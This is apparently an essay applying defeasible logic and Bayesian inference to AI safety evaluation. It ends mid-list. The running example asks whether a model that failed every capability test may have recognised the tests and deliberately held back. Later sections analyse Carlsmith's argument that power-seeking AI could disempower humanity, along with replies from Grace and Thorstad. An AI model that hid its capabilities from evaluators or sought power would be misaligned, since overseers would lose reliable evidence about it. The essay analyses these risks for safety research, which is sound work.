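Dung proved that his different ways of choosing the surviving arguments all give the same result if there is no endless chain of attacks. A loop of arguments that attack one another counts as an endless chain. Suppose C comes from one auditor, and a second auditor argues that the first is unreliable (argument D). If C also includes the claim that the second auditor is unreliable, C and D attack each other. Every argument on the list then has an attacker, so the procedure cannot start and leaves all four arguments undecided, including A.

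Under Dung's less cautious methods, a reasoner can either accept A and C and reject B and D, or accept B and D and reject A and C. Each position is consistent and includes a reply to every attack on it. Caminada therefore distinguishes arguments accepted in at least one reasonable position from arguments accepted in all of them. A developer who has to justify a release should be able to show that A is accepted in every reasonable position, because if one were enough, she could choose which auditor to believe.

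When C reinstates A, it only removes the evidence that the model recognised the tests. It is not evidence that the model failed to recognise them. We accept A again because the procedure accepts any argument without a surviving attacker. That is reasonable if people have looked hard for objections and found only B. But if nobody has looked for signs that the model recognised the tests, B will not be on the list and the procedure will accept A at once, so the most poorly reviewed argument can be the easiest to accept. Caminada mentions in a footnote that reinstatement can cause problems.

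### Should an extra premise replace the defeasible step?

Some people would avoid all this by making the inference valid. They would add a premise that the tests were representative:

- The model failed every test.
- If the tests were representative and the model had X, it would have passed at least one.
- The tests were representative.

So the model lacks X.

B now attacks a premise, so it has changed from an undercutting defeater to an undermining one. The uncertainty has moved from the inference to the premises.

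Kyburg (2013) analyses this choice in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, using two patterns of argument from the philosopher Carl Hempel. In the first, premises that include probabilities deductively entail a conclusion about a probability. The developer uses this pattern when she infers from her three credences that the probability that release is acceptable is at least 0.84. In the second, the premises make a claim highly probable and the reasoner asserts the claim outright. In Kyburg's example, someone concludes from a 95% chance of rain that the picnic will be a disaster, rather than that it will probably be one. She has stopped taking the alternative seriously for now, although a new forecast could change her mind.

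The main advantage of the rewritten argument is that its assumptions are visible, as the release example showed. A reviewer can ask what evidence there is that the tests were representative. According to Kyburg, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap went further and regarded outright conclusions as mere shorthand for reasoning with probabilities.

Kyburg agrees that we can, in principle, replace any single outright conclusion with a calculation. Write L for "the model lacks X" and R for "release poses no unacceptable risk through X". Then:

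P(R) = P(R | L) × P(L) + P(R | not L) × P(not L)

Treating a conclusion as certain in further reasoning is safe only when it is close to certain. Suppose that P(R | L) is 0.95. A developer who accepts L and ignores her doubts about it will give R a credence of 0.95. If her credence in L is 0.99, the formula puts R between 0.94 and 0.95, so ignoring her doubts makes almost no difference. If it is 0.89, as in the previous section, R could be as low as 0.846, so she may be overestimating R by about ten percentage points.

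They are also unsafe to combine freely. In another of Kyburg's examples, a Frisbee team considers inviting John, who appears to be under six feet tall and to weigh more than 250 pounds. Almost nobody with both characteristics is athletic. The measurements of his height and weight may each be reliable enough to accept alone, but not reliable enough together to support the conclusion that he is unathletic. If either is wrong, he may well be athletic, since many short people and many heavy people are.

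This is the lottery paradox on a small scale, which Pollock and Kyburg resolve differently. If some ticket will win and all the others will lose, then this ticket will win. So the arguments that the other tickets will lose together rebut the equally good argument that this one will lose. Pollock concludes that all these arguments defeat one another and that we should not accept that any given ticket will lose. Kyburg accepts the claim that a ticket will lose for each ticket separately, but not the conjunction of those claims. Suppose a reviewer learned that exactly one of a hundred equally well-supported claims about a model was false. Pollock would have her give up all hundred, whereas Kyburg would let her keep using each one by itself. Kyburg's answer seems more practical, as long as she remembers not to combine the claims.

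### The case against rewriting

The best argument against rewriting defeasible inferences as deductive ones is that the list of exceptions never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point about scientific laws that hold only when nothing interferes. To reason deductively from such a law, we would have to write every possible interference into it, including kinds nobody has imagined. The same is true of tests, because the next one may go wrong in a way nobody has thought of.

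The word "representative" cannot cover every exception and still mean something that people can check. If it means that nothing happened that could make a model with X fail every test, the second premise of the rewritten argument is trivially true and the whole dispute is about the third. If it means something checkable, such as that the tasks resembled attacks on real networks, the second premise has exceptions again, because a model with X could fail realistic tasks if it recognised them as tests.

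Kyburg raises different objections, one of which is that people don't reason in the rewritten way. They accept well-supported claims and build on them, and he thinks we should not dismiss this habit lightly, because habits of thought developed over many millennia often work. He cites no experiments. Even if he is right about the habit, it developed long before anyone had to judge whether a machine was hiding an ability, so its past success is weak evidence that it works for AI tests.

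Pollock's stronger objection is that the rewritten argument needs premises of its own, which people usually reach by defeasible inference. He held that "All interesting reasoning outside mathematics involves defeasible steps." In one of his examples, a theory of the weather gives the probability of rain for each value of the air pressure, but we have to infer the pressure from a barometer reading. Similarly, the developer infers from a log file that the model failed every task, and she infers from a comparison with some real attacks that the tests were representative.

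If we traced every premise back to the raw observations and attached probabilities all the way down, the calculation would grow quickly, as Kyburg points out. The probability of a conclusion that depends on k uncertain pieces of data is a sum of up to 2^k terms, one for each combination of true and false. With twenty pieces of data, the sum can have more than a million terms. The calculation also needs starting probabilities. If two people disagree about those, deduction alone won't settle the disagreement, and using data to settle it will again require inferences that are not deductive.

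The computer scientist David Israel also defended deduction. He argued that non-monotonic logic confuses logic with inference, because what follows from a set of premises never changes and only what a person should infer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that defeasible logic has uses besides telling people what to infer, such as planning and scientific explanation. Even if Israel is right about the word "logic", the tester still has to decide whether to go on believing that the tests were representative, and the rewritten argument doesn't settle that question.

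The computer scientist John McCarthy developed a method called circumscription, which combines the two approaches. The tester adopts the rule that if a model fails every test and nothing about the testing was abnormal, the model lacks X. She assumes that there are as few abnormalities as her information allows. The conclusion follows validly from her premises, but she holds the premise that nothing was abnormal only by default. When she learns that a model recognised its tests, she counts this as an abnormality, and the conclusion no longer follows. She doesn't need to list every possible abnormality in advance.

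This suggests that exceptions people can name and investigate, such as recognition of the tests or a blocked command, are worth stating as explicit premises. The assumption that nothing else went wrong can remain a default, which the tester gives up as soon as she has a reason to. The rewritten argument still depends on a defeasible step, but that step is now in the support for a premise.

### How strong is a surviving argument?

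Dung's procedure sorts arguments into accepted, rejected and undecided, with no degrees within these groups. A has the same status whether the model failed five tests or five thousand. Its status after C defeats B is also the same as if nobody had raised B. Yet the tester may reasonably remain a little suspicious, because a model can recognise tests without leaving evidence in a log. The tester can use Bayesian inference to work out how much suspicion should remain.

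Pollock tried to add degrees of strength to defeasible reasoning. By his "weakest link" principle, an argument with no rivals is as strong as the weakest of its premises and inferential steps. If we treated the credences in the release example as degrees of strength, the conclusion would have a strength of 0.90, the credence in the second premise. An argument with ten premises at 0.95 would have a strength of 0.95, although the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0.50. A reviewer who mistook these strengths for probabilities could therefore be badly overconfident.

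Pollock also denied that two separate arguments for a conclusion can justify it better than either does alone. On his view, if a second team ran different tests and the model failed those too, the conclusion that it lacks X would be no better justified, unless the tester built a new argument from both sets of results together. This is hard to accept, since a second set of independent tests is usually worth running.

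He did change his mind about weak defeaters, arguing in his 2001 paper that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference may still reduce the strength of its conclusion. A slight sign that the model recognised the tests should therefore make the developer somewhat less confident, even if it doesn't make her withdraw the conclusion. Dung's procedure cannot make this adjustment. If company policy requires a credence of 0.90 before release, she cannot tell from A's survival whether she has reached it.

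## Bayesian inference from incomplete evidence

The developer can work out whether she has reached a credence of 0.90 once she has the two numbers missing from her three premises. Suppose her prior for X (her credence in it before the test) was 0.30, and a model without X would fail every task with probability 1 because the tasks are too hard to pass by luck.

### The release example as an update

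Her credence in premise 2, that a model with X would have passed at least one task, was 0.90. If we read this as a conditional probability, a model with X had a 0.10 chance of failing every task. The failures are then ten times as probable if the model lacks X as they are if it has X, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "the model lacks X" is 10. By Bayes's rule:

P(X | failed every task) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70) = 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.041

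Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have X, and 30 of those would fail every task. All 700 models without X would fail too. Of the 730 that fail, 30 have X, which is about 4.1%.

Suppose that releasing a model with X is never acceptable, and that releasing one without X is acceptable with probability 0.95. Her credence that release is acceptable is then 0.959 × 0.95, or about 0.911, which narrowly meets a company policy requiring at least 0.90. But she was 99% sure of the test record, not certain. If she allows for the remaining 1% using Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes's rule to uncertain evidence, her credence falls to 0.902. Suppose she then checks the record and becomes certain of it.

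The 0.90 in this calculation is the probability that the model passes at least one task, given that it has X. This differs from the probability of the material conditional "if the model has X, it passes at least one task". That conditional is false only if the model has X and fails every task. Before the test, the probability of that outcome was 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, so the material conditional had a probability of 0.97.

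If her credence in the material conditional is still 0.90 after the test, her credence that the model lacks X must also be about 0.90, whatever her prior was. If 0.90 is instead a conditional probability, her credence after the test depends on her prior. A developer whose prior for X was 0.90 would still have a credence of 0.47 in X after the model had failed every task.

An example in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity* (Eva and Hartmann 2018) shows how confusing a conditional probability with the probability of a material conditional can distort a calculation. There is gold in exactly one of a country's four quarters, north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east, each equally likely. If the gold is in the west, the probability that it is in the south-west is 1/2, so anyone who hears this from an informant has learned nothing new. But the material conditional "if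 the gold is in the west, it is in the south-west" has a probability of 3/4, because it is false only if the gold is in the north-west. Somebody who lowered that probability to 1/2 would have to raise her credence in the north-west from 1/4 to 1/2 for no reason. If the developer made the same mistake before the test, lowering the probability of her material conditional from 0.97 to 0.90 and scaling her other credences to fit, she would end up with a credence of 13% in X instead of 4.1%.

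### Undercutting and the likelihood ratio

After reading the log in which the model seemed to remark that its task looked artificial, the developer estimates that a model with X would have had a 0.5 chance of recognising the tests, and that if it did, it would have failed them all with probability 0.9. If it did not recognise them, its chance of failing them all is still 0.10. So:

P(failed every task | X) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

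A model without X would have failed anyway, so the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2, and her credence in X rises to 17.6%. The undercutting defeater weakens the test result as evidence for X without changing the result itself.

When the engineer finds that the log came from a different model, the developer lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 rather than to zero, because a model can recognise a test without leaving a trace in a log.

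| Chance that a model with X recognises the tests | Chance that it fails every task | Likelihood ratio for lacking X | Credence in X | Credence that release is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 4.1% | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 17.6% | 0.782 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 7.2% | 0.882 |

Under Dung's procedure, the engineer's discovery fully restores the original argument, but in the Bayesian calculation it restores only part of her confidence. Her credence is now 0.882, too low for the company's policy. If she had allowed from the start for a 0.1 chance that a capable model would recognise the tests, she would have begun at 7.2% and returned to exactly 7.2% once the engineer answered the objection. She has lost only the extra confidence that came from not having thought of the possibility.

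If she learns for certain that the model recognised the tests, and a model without X was just as likely to recognise them, the ratio is only 1/0.9 and her credence in X is 27.8%, close to the 30% she started with. This fits the usual Bayesian account of an undercutting defeater, which Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, describe as returning the probability of a claim roughly to what it was before the evidence. But recognising a test may take ability, so the same discovery can both undercut the test result and provide some evidence for X. If models with X recognise these tests half the time and models without X only a quarter of the time, her credence in X rises to about 44%, well above her prior.

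Rebutting evidence has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose there is an unconfirmed report that the model once broke into a network, and this report is four times as probable if the model has X as if it lacks X. Combined with the original failures, this gives a ratio of 10/4, or 2.5, in favour of lacking X, and a credence in X of 14.6%. The philosopher Douglas Walton thinks that probability handles such conflicts badly. In his example, a small man accuses a large man of assault. It is implausible that the small man would attack someone who could easily beat him, but also implausible that the large man would attack him in front of witnesses. Walton concludes that a claim and its negation can both be plausible, though their probabilities must add up to 1. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, reply that this is conflicting evidence, which a court must eventually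 combine into one judgement. That seems right for a developer too, since she will either release the model or not.

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raises a more technical objection. Suppose I see a bike that looks red. Before looking, I thought that the bike's colour had nothing to do with whether my colour vision was working. As Brian Miller explains, if I simply update on the bike's being red, the two claims must stay independent. Learning that my vision is faulty would then not change my belief about the bike, which is absurd. Miller answers that updating is only part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part can make the two claims depend on each other. *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber 2014) also denies that there is a problem.

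The developer avoids the difficulty because she updates on the test result rather than directly on "the model lacks X". Before the test, whether the model recognises the tests and whether it has X may be independent. After it fails every test, they are not, since the probability of X is 27.8% if the model recognised the tests and 4.1% if it didn't. The developer would face the difficulty if she had read only a summary saying "probably lacks X", adjusted her credence to match, and kept no record of why. A testing team should therefore report its results and methods along with its verdict.

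### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The developer's inference from the failures is a version of the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown that it is true, or the reverse. Logic textbooks have treated it as a fallacy since John Locke, usually with bad examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". But people also infer that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects, and nobody calls that a fallacy if the trials were good. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that the ghost and drug arguments have more in common than logic textbooks suggest, and that the textbook examples are just weak arguments.

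In Hahn and Oaksford's account, the strength of such an argument depends on three numbers. One is the prior. The others are the test's sensitivity, which is the probability of a positive result if the thing is there, and its selectivity, the probability of a negative result if it is not. For the release example:

P(lacks X | no task passed) = selectivity × P(lacks X) / [selectivity × P(lacks X) + (1 − sensitivity) × P(X)]

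With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a selectivity of 1, this gives 0.959, as before. The discovery about recognition lowered the sensitivity to 0.50. A positive result would have been conclusive here, because no model without X passes a task. Hahn and Oaksford think that positive evidence is usually stronger than negative evidence. With a prior of 50%, it is stronger whenever the selectivity is higher than the sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. They say that many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions.

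The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't is weak, because nobody could prove it even if there were no ghosts. The lack of proof is about equally probable whether or not ghosts exist, so it is almost no evidence that they do. The same applies to the argument that a model is dangerous because tests have not ruled out danger. If the tests were very unlikely to rule out danger even for a harmless model, their failure to do so barely changes the probability that the model is dangerous.

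An argument from negative evidence can still be strong when the record is complete or nearly so. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives an example in which you ask whether your colleague Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser replies that he hasn't said he isn't. That reply is no evidence either way if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith is coming. Similarly, a railway timetable lists every stop, so a train that shows no stop at Hatfield doesn't stop there. An incident's absence from a log of every known incident with a model would therefore be stronger evidence that it didn't happen than its absence from a folder of whatever staff happened to report.

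Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people are sensitive to these factors. They gave 73 students and staff short dialogues and asked how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21. Positive arguments were rated slightly higher than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27), and a character's stronger prior belief raised the ratings only from 4.32 to 4.47. All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the Bayesian account predicts. This is evidence that people respond to the right factors, but not that their judgements are correct, and the small effect of prior belief leaves open whether they give the factors the right weight.

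The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as a general rule. Stephens (2011) gives a short proof in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. Suppose bear tracks in the snow are more likely if a bear has visited my cabin than if none has. Then having no tracks must be more likely if no bear has visited, so their absence is evidence that none has. This conclusion depends on my having looked. If I never go outside, I will see no tracks whether or not there was a bear. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow isn't evidence either way. Similarly, failed tests are not evidence that a model lacks a capability if a capable model would certainly have failed them on purpose.

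This corrects a weakness in Dung's procedure, under which unexamined arguments are the easiest to accept. For a Bayesian, a lack of reported signs that the model recognised its tests is evidence only to the extent that somebody looked for them. Stephens adds that his result gives only the direction in which a credence should move, so one night without tracks may be very weak evidence.

The opposite error is to treat missing evidence as support for a hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* describes a congressional hearing in February 1942, where somebody pointed out to Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that the sabotage was being saved for later. But if sabotage would have raised the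 probability of a plot, its absence must lower it. A prior is the average of the credences one could end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so the outcomes can't all raise it. In the release example, the model had a 0.27 chance of passing a task, which would have taken the developer's credence in X to 1, and a 0.73 chance of failing them all, which took it to 0.041. The average is 0.30, her prior.

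So "it failed every test, which is exactly what a deceptive model would do" is a bad argument that the model has X. It is partly right, because the probability that the model has X *and* fails every test has risen from 3% to 4.1%, but the probability that it has X in any form has fallen by much more.

Omissions from a report can also be evidence. *'Damned by faint praise'* offers a Bayesian explanation of why weak positive information sometimes lowers people's opinion of something. If a referee writes only that a candidate is punctual, the reader may infer that there was nothing better to say. Similarly, if a developer reports only that a model failed some easy hacking tasks, an informed reader who would expect her to mention failures on hard tasks too may become more worried.

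### One long chain or several lines of evidence

An argument from uncertain premises tends to get weaker with each premise it needs, but separate pieces of evidence for one conclusion can make that conclusion stronger. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) illustrates this in *Probability Theory* with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night, sees a jewellery shop with a broken window, and then sees a masked man climb out with a bag of jewels. The man could be the owner, on his way home from a masquerade party without his key, rescuing his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the window. Nothing the policeman has seen rules this out, but Jaynes observes that the conclusion that the man is dishonest is almost as convincing as a deduction.

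Likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied if, once we know whether the model has X, learning one result would not change the probability of the others. Suppose the model gives reassuring results in the developer's own tests, in an outside laboratory's tests, and in a trial on a copy of a company network, and each result is three times as probable if the model lacks X. If the results meet this condition, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the developer's credence in X falls from 30% to about 1.6%. Any one of the results alone would have lowered it only to 12.5%.

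All three results, however, assume that a model with X would not recognise the situation as a test. Suppose that there is a 0.2 chance that such a model would see through all three and hold back every time. To keep each separate ratio at 3, let its chance of a reassuring result be 1/6 in each trial if it doesn't see through them. A model without X always gives reassuring results. Then:

P(three reassuring results | X) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/6)³ ≈ 0.204

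The combined ratio is about 4.9 instead of 27, and the credence in X is 8.0%. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because a model with X always has at least a 0.2 chance of giving a reassuring result, so the ratio cannot exceed 5. To do better, the developer needs either evidence that does not depend on the same assumption, such as an inspection of the model's internal workings, or a way to lower that 0.2 minimum.

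Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) draws a related distinction. Sequence thinking breaks a decision into a series of questions, makes a best guess on each, combines the guesses in a single model and accepts the result. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight given to any uncertain perspective, however extreme its conclusion. The three-premise argument for release is an example of sequence thinking.

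Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might cut her estimate for the second charity by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the first charity, and by another 95% because charities like the first have a better record. That leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but she may still choose the space charity if that estimate was large enough. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as a minor point in the space charity's favour and choose the vaccines.

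Karnofsky objects to sequence thinking mainly because a single bad or missing number can ruin the result. For example, the economist Robin Hanson argued for having one's body frozen after death, using ten propositions that he gave probabilities of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been 0.00001, or if he forgot a condition that improbable, his final estimate is far too high. Karnofsky also notes that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models without giving any one of them too much weight. He still values sequence thinking for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it states its assumptions openly enough for others to criticise them.

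There is often a Bayesian reason to limit the weight of an uncertain argument. Suppose that a result is certain if some claim is true and appears to have only a one in 1,000 chance of occurring if the claim is false. If there is also a 10% chance that the method was so flawed that it would have given this result regardless, the likelihood ratio is about 10 instead of 1,000. The chance that a method is flawed therefore limits how far its result should move our credences, but it doesn't justify ignoring how much is at stake. Karnofsky admits that his approach can give equal weight to "this charity is better run" and "this charity's goal is 200 billion times as important".

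Cluster thinking can count the same evidence more than once, a weakness that matters especially for new technology. One of Karnofsky's perspectives is that conventional wisdom is correct and that strange conclusions need stronger support. Expert opinion and the record of similar cases may favour the same answer because both draw on the same past. If so, they should not count as separate evidence, just as three tests should not if a model would recognise them all as tests. Weighing several perspectives is still better than trusting one, provided someone has considered what they have in common.

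### Where the priors come from

All of these calculations depend on the prior of 0.30, and critics of Bayesian reasoning have long asked where such numbers come from. The choice of prior can matter a great deal. With a prior of 0.90, the credence in X was still 47% after the model had failed every task.

Some priors come from experience. Jaynes remarks that if policemen saw men climb out of jewellery shops every night, and the men always turned out to be innocent, they would soon ignore it. If three of the last ten comparable models had X, 0.30 is a reasonable prior for the next one. We have no such record for capabilities that no earlier model had.

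One traditional substitute is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we see no relevant difference between them. But the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Hahn and Oaksford describe an urn of white and coloured balls, where half the coloured balls are red and half are blue. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 if we divide the balls into white and coloured, but 1/3 if we divide them into white, red and blue.

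The same problem arises for X. If we give equal credence to the model having X and lacking it, the prior for X is 1/2, and the failed tests reduce it to about 9%. If we instead give equal credence to three possibilities, the prior for X is 2/3: the model lacks X, has X and will show it, or has X and will hide it. The failed tests eliminate only the second possibility, so the credence in X becomes 1/2. Indifference therefore gives very different answers from the same tests, depending on how the possibilities are divided.

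Hahn and Oaksford reply that nobody can be indifferent about everything at once, because an opinion about one thing always commits us to opinions about others. They add that choosing how to describe a situation is a problem for every formal method, not only Bayesian reasoning. They also point out that the choice need not matter for long, because as we draw more balls, our estimate will approach the true proportion whether we began with 1/2 or 1/3. In general, people with different priors will converge if they have enough suitable data, unless one of them began with a credence of 0 or 1.

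The first reply is fair, but it doesn't tell the developer which description to use. The second depends on the word "suitable". Drawing balls gives different results for different urns, but a model that lacks X and one that has X but always hides it give the same results in every test that the concealing model can recognise. Baker-Hytch and Benton make the corresponding point about perception, that something looking red can never favour "it is red" over "it isn't red but looks red". Two developers who start with different credences in a perfectly concealed capability will therefore disagree about it in the same proportion after a thousand failed tests. To converge, they need evidence that such a model could not fake.

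If two people with different priors accept the same likelihood ratio for a test result, they can see that their remaining disagreement comes from what they believed before the test. Hahn and Oaksford consider it a virtue of Bayesian theory that it allows legitimate disagreement of this kind where evidence is scarce.

### Hypotheses nobody has listed, and false precision

A Bayesian calculation covers only the possibilities someone has put into it. When the developer first thought that a model might recognise its tests, she changed the set of possibilities rather than just updating on a new fact, and Bayes's rule doesn't specify how to make that change. Karnofsky gives this as one reason for distrusting a single model of the world, which may be "missing key parameters entirely".

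The standard Bayesian remedy is to reserve some probability for explanations nobody has thought of. Suppose the developer adds to her original calculation a 0.05 chance that some unknown fault would make any model with X fail every task. The probability that such a model fails every task is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.145. Her credence in X rises from 4.1% to 5.9%, and her credence that release is acceptable falls to 0.894, which is below the company's requirement. The 0.05 is a guess, but leaving it out would amount to guessing zero, which is surely worse. She could improve the guess by finding out how often people have later discovered faults in evaluations that seemed sound.

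The last objection is that such numbers are more precise than our knowledge. Walton and others have complained that people often cannot assign numerical values to the premises of an argument. Hahn and Oaksford answer that a probability expresses uncertainty, and that people can use one without knowing precisely how uncertain they are. Small differences in probability often don't matter, just as it often doesn't matter whether a length is 5.5 or 5.7 centimetres. They suggest using a coarse scale of perhaps five values, or intervals, where a single number would mislead.

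They also recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the developer thinks her prior is between 0.20 and 0.40, and that a model with X had a 0.05 to 0.20 chance of failing every task. Her credence in X after the test then lies between about 1% and 12%. Reporting it as 4.1% without giving this range would be misleading.

She can also work backwards from the decision. To reach a credence of 0.90 that release is acceptable, she needs a credence in X of no more than about 5.3%. If the likelihood ratio is 10, her prior can be as high as 0.36. If a capable model had a 0.1 chance of recognising the tests, the ratio is 5.6 and her prior can be no higher than 0.24. If it had a 0.5 chance, the ratio is 2 and the limit is 0.10. A colleague whose prior is 0.25 instead of her 0.30 would reach the same decision as her at any of these ratios.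 Both priors are low enough to justify release if the ratio is 10, and too high if it is 5.6 or 2. If they think it is 5.6, they would do better to look for stronger evidence about whether the model could have recognised the tests than to argue about the prior.

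## The argument that power-seeking AI would cause a catastrophe

Unlike the model in the release example, future models can't be tested yet, so arguments about their dangers rest more on judgement. Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is easier to examine than most because he stated each premise separately and attached a credence to each.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimates how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, where an existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to find out whether the premises were true.

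The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
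|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
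| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, for instance if somebody built APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The increase need not reflect a dramatic change of mind, since raising the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57%, and leaving the others unchanged, would bring the total to 10.4%.

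Carlsmith's 65% credence in premise 4, that APS systems will do a trillion dollars of damage, is conditional on the first three premises being true. His credence that all four are true is only 13.5%.

Premises 5 and 6, that power-seeking AI will disempower humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe, entail the conclusion on their own. The first four premises describe how the disempowerment might happen, and Carlsmith uses them to estimate the probability of premise 5.

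### What supports each premise

Carlsmith's credence in premise 1 is a forecast that draws on expert opinion and on investigations at Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked. He encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. Physical limits on the brain also suggest that machines could exceed human abilities, but not when they will. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing. This objection does little to weaken premise 1, since an APS system only has to beat the best humans at certain tasks.

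Premise 2 is an economic claim. Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks that people want AI to perform. His main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without these abilities.

Grace (2022) raises a different doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointing out that "goal-directed" can mean several things. A system that always does whatever maximises some fixed score has a reason to control anything that affects the score, which may include every resource within reach. But a system can push towards a goal without behaving like this. Grace imagines one that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would not look for strange new ways to tidy houses, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. An AI system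 that tries to make Walmart profitable might likewise forecast sales and plan strategy without considering how to manipulate everybody's brains.

Grace adds that if single-minded maximisers tend to cause damage, their owners will often suffer from it too, so the market should favour less goal-directed systems. She concedes that the market will probably still favour more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people.

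In one scenario Grace sketched in 2022, most demand was for systems that transform inputs, such as image generators. That looks less likely now that companies sell AI agents widely. Her point about degrees of goal-directedness still holds, but it mostly counts against a later premise. APS systems have to plan but don't have to maximise anything, so her Walmart system might well be one. If so, premise 2 could be true even if the systems don't seek much power.

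Premise 3 is supported by technical claims about machine learning. Developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of its behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what it is trying to achieve. Power helps with many objectives, so a system with the wrong objective may seek power that nobody meant it to have. But Carlsmith gives the premise a probability of only 40%, because it concerns only the situations that systems will actually meet. Developers might train strongly against power-seeking, limit what a system can do and monitor it. He also regards pretending to be harmless in order to get released as fairly specific behaviour, because the system has to care what happens after its release, stand to gain from it and escape detection.

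Grace objects that an AI system's values don't have to match ours exactly. Human values already differ, so if a system's values fell within the human range, the outcome should be no worse on average than if other people's values had shaped the future. Incentives also keep many badly motivated people from doing much harm, though she expects them to work less well on more capable creatures. Nobody knows how far a system's values are likely to differ from ours or how large a difference is safe, and we would need to know both to conclude that imperfect alignment would cause a catastrophe.

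Premises 4 and 5 are largely predictions about institutions. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent it. Carlsmith also expects smaller incidents to provide warning first. But he thinks the least responsible developers will accept risks that put pressure on the rest, and he is pessimistic about international coordination because of the record on climate change.

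Even after damage on that scale, people might regain control. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and humanity has so far refrained from cloning people. Carlsmith thinks such a response could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes, if safe systems cost more or performed worse than risky ones, or if some systems behaved well only until they were strong enough to stop doing so.

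Premise 6 is a moral judgement, and Carlsmith says he has thought about it less than the others. Someone might deny it on the grounds that sufficiently intelligent systems will discover what is right and do it. Carlsmith answers that a system built to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets cleverer. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) lists other grounds for denying the premise, such as that our successors might be wiser than we are. It also cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment". AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, deprive them of the ability to build a good life, or take away their influence over where civilisation is heading. Bales argues that many of these would not be existential catastrophes. Anyone who gives premise 6 a credence of 95% should therefore use "disempowerment" in the same sense in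 both premise 5 and premise 6.

### Power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have tried to formalize the idea behind premises 3 and 4 mathematically. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, keeping more options open is best.

In a small example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that cares enough about the future will enter the room. Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this result to much larger environments. They only conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

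Nobody disputes the proof. Thorstad disputes the step from the theorem to real AI systems, which requires three claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
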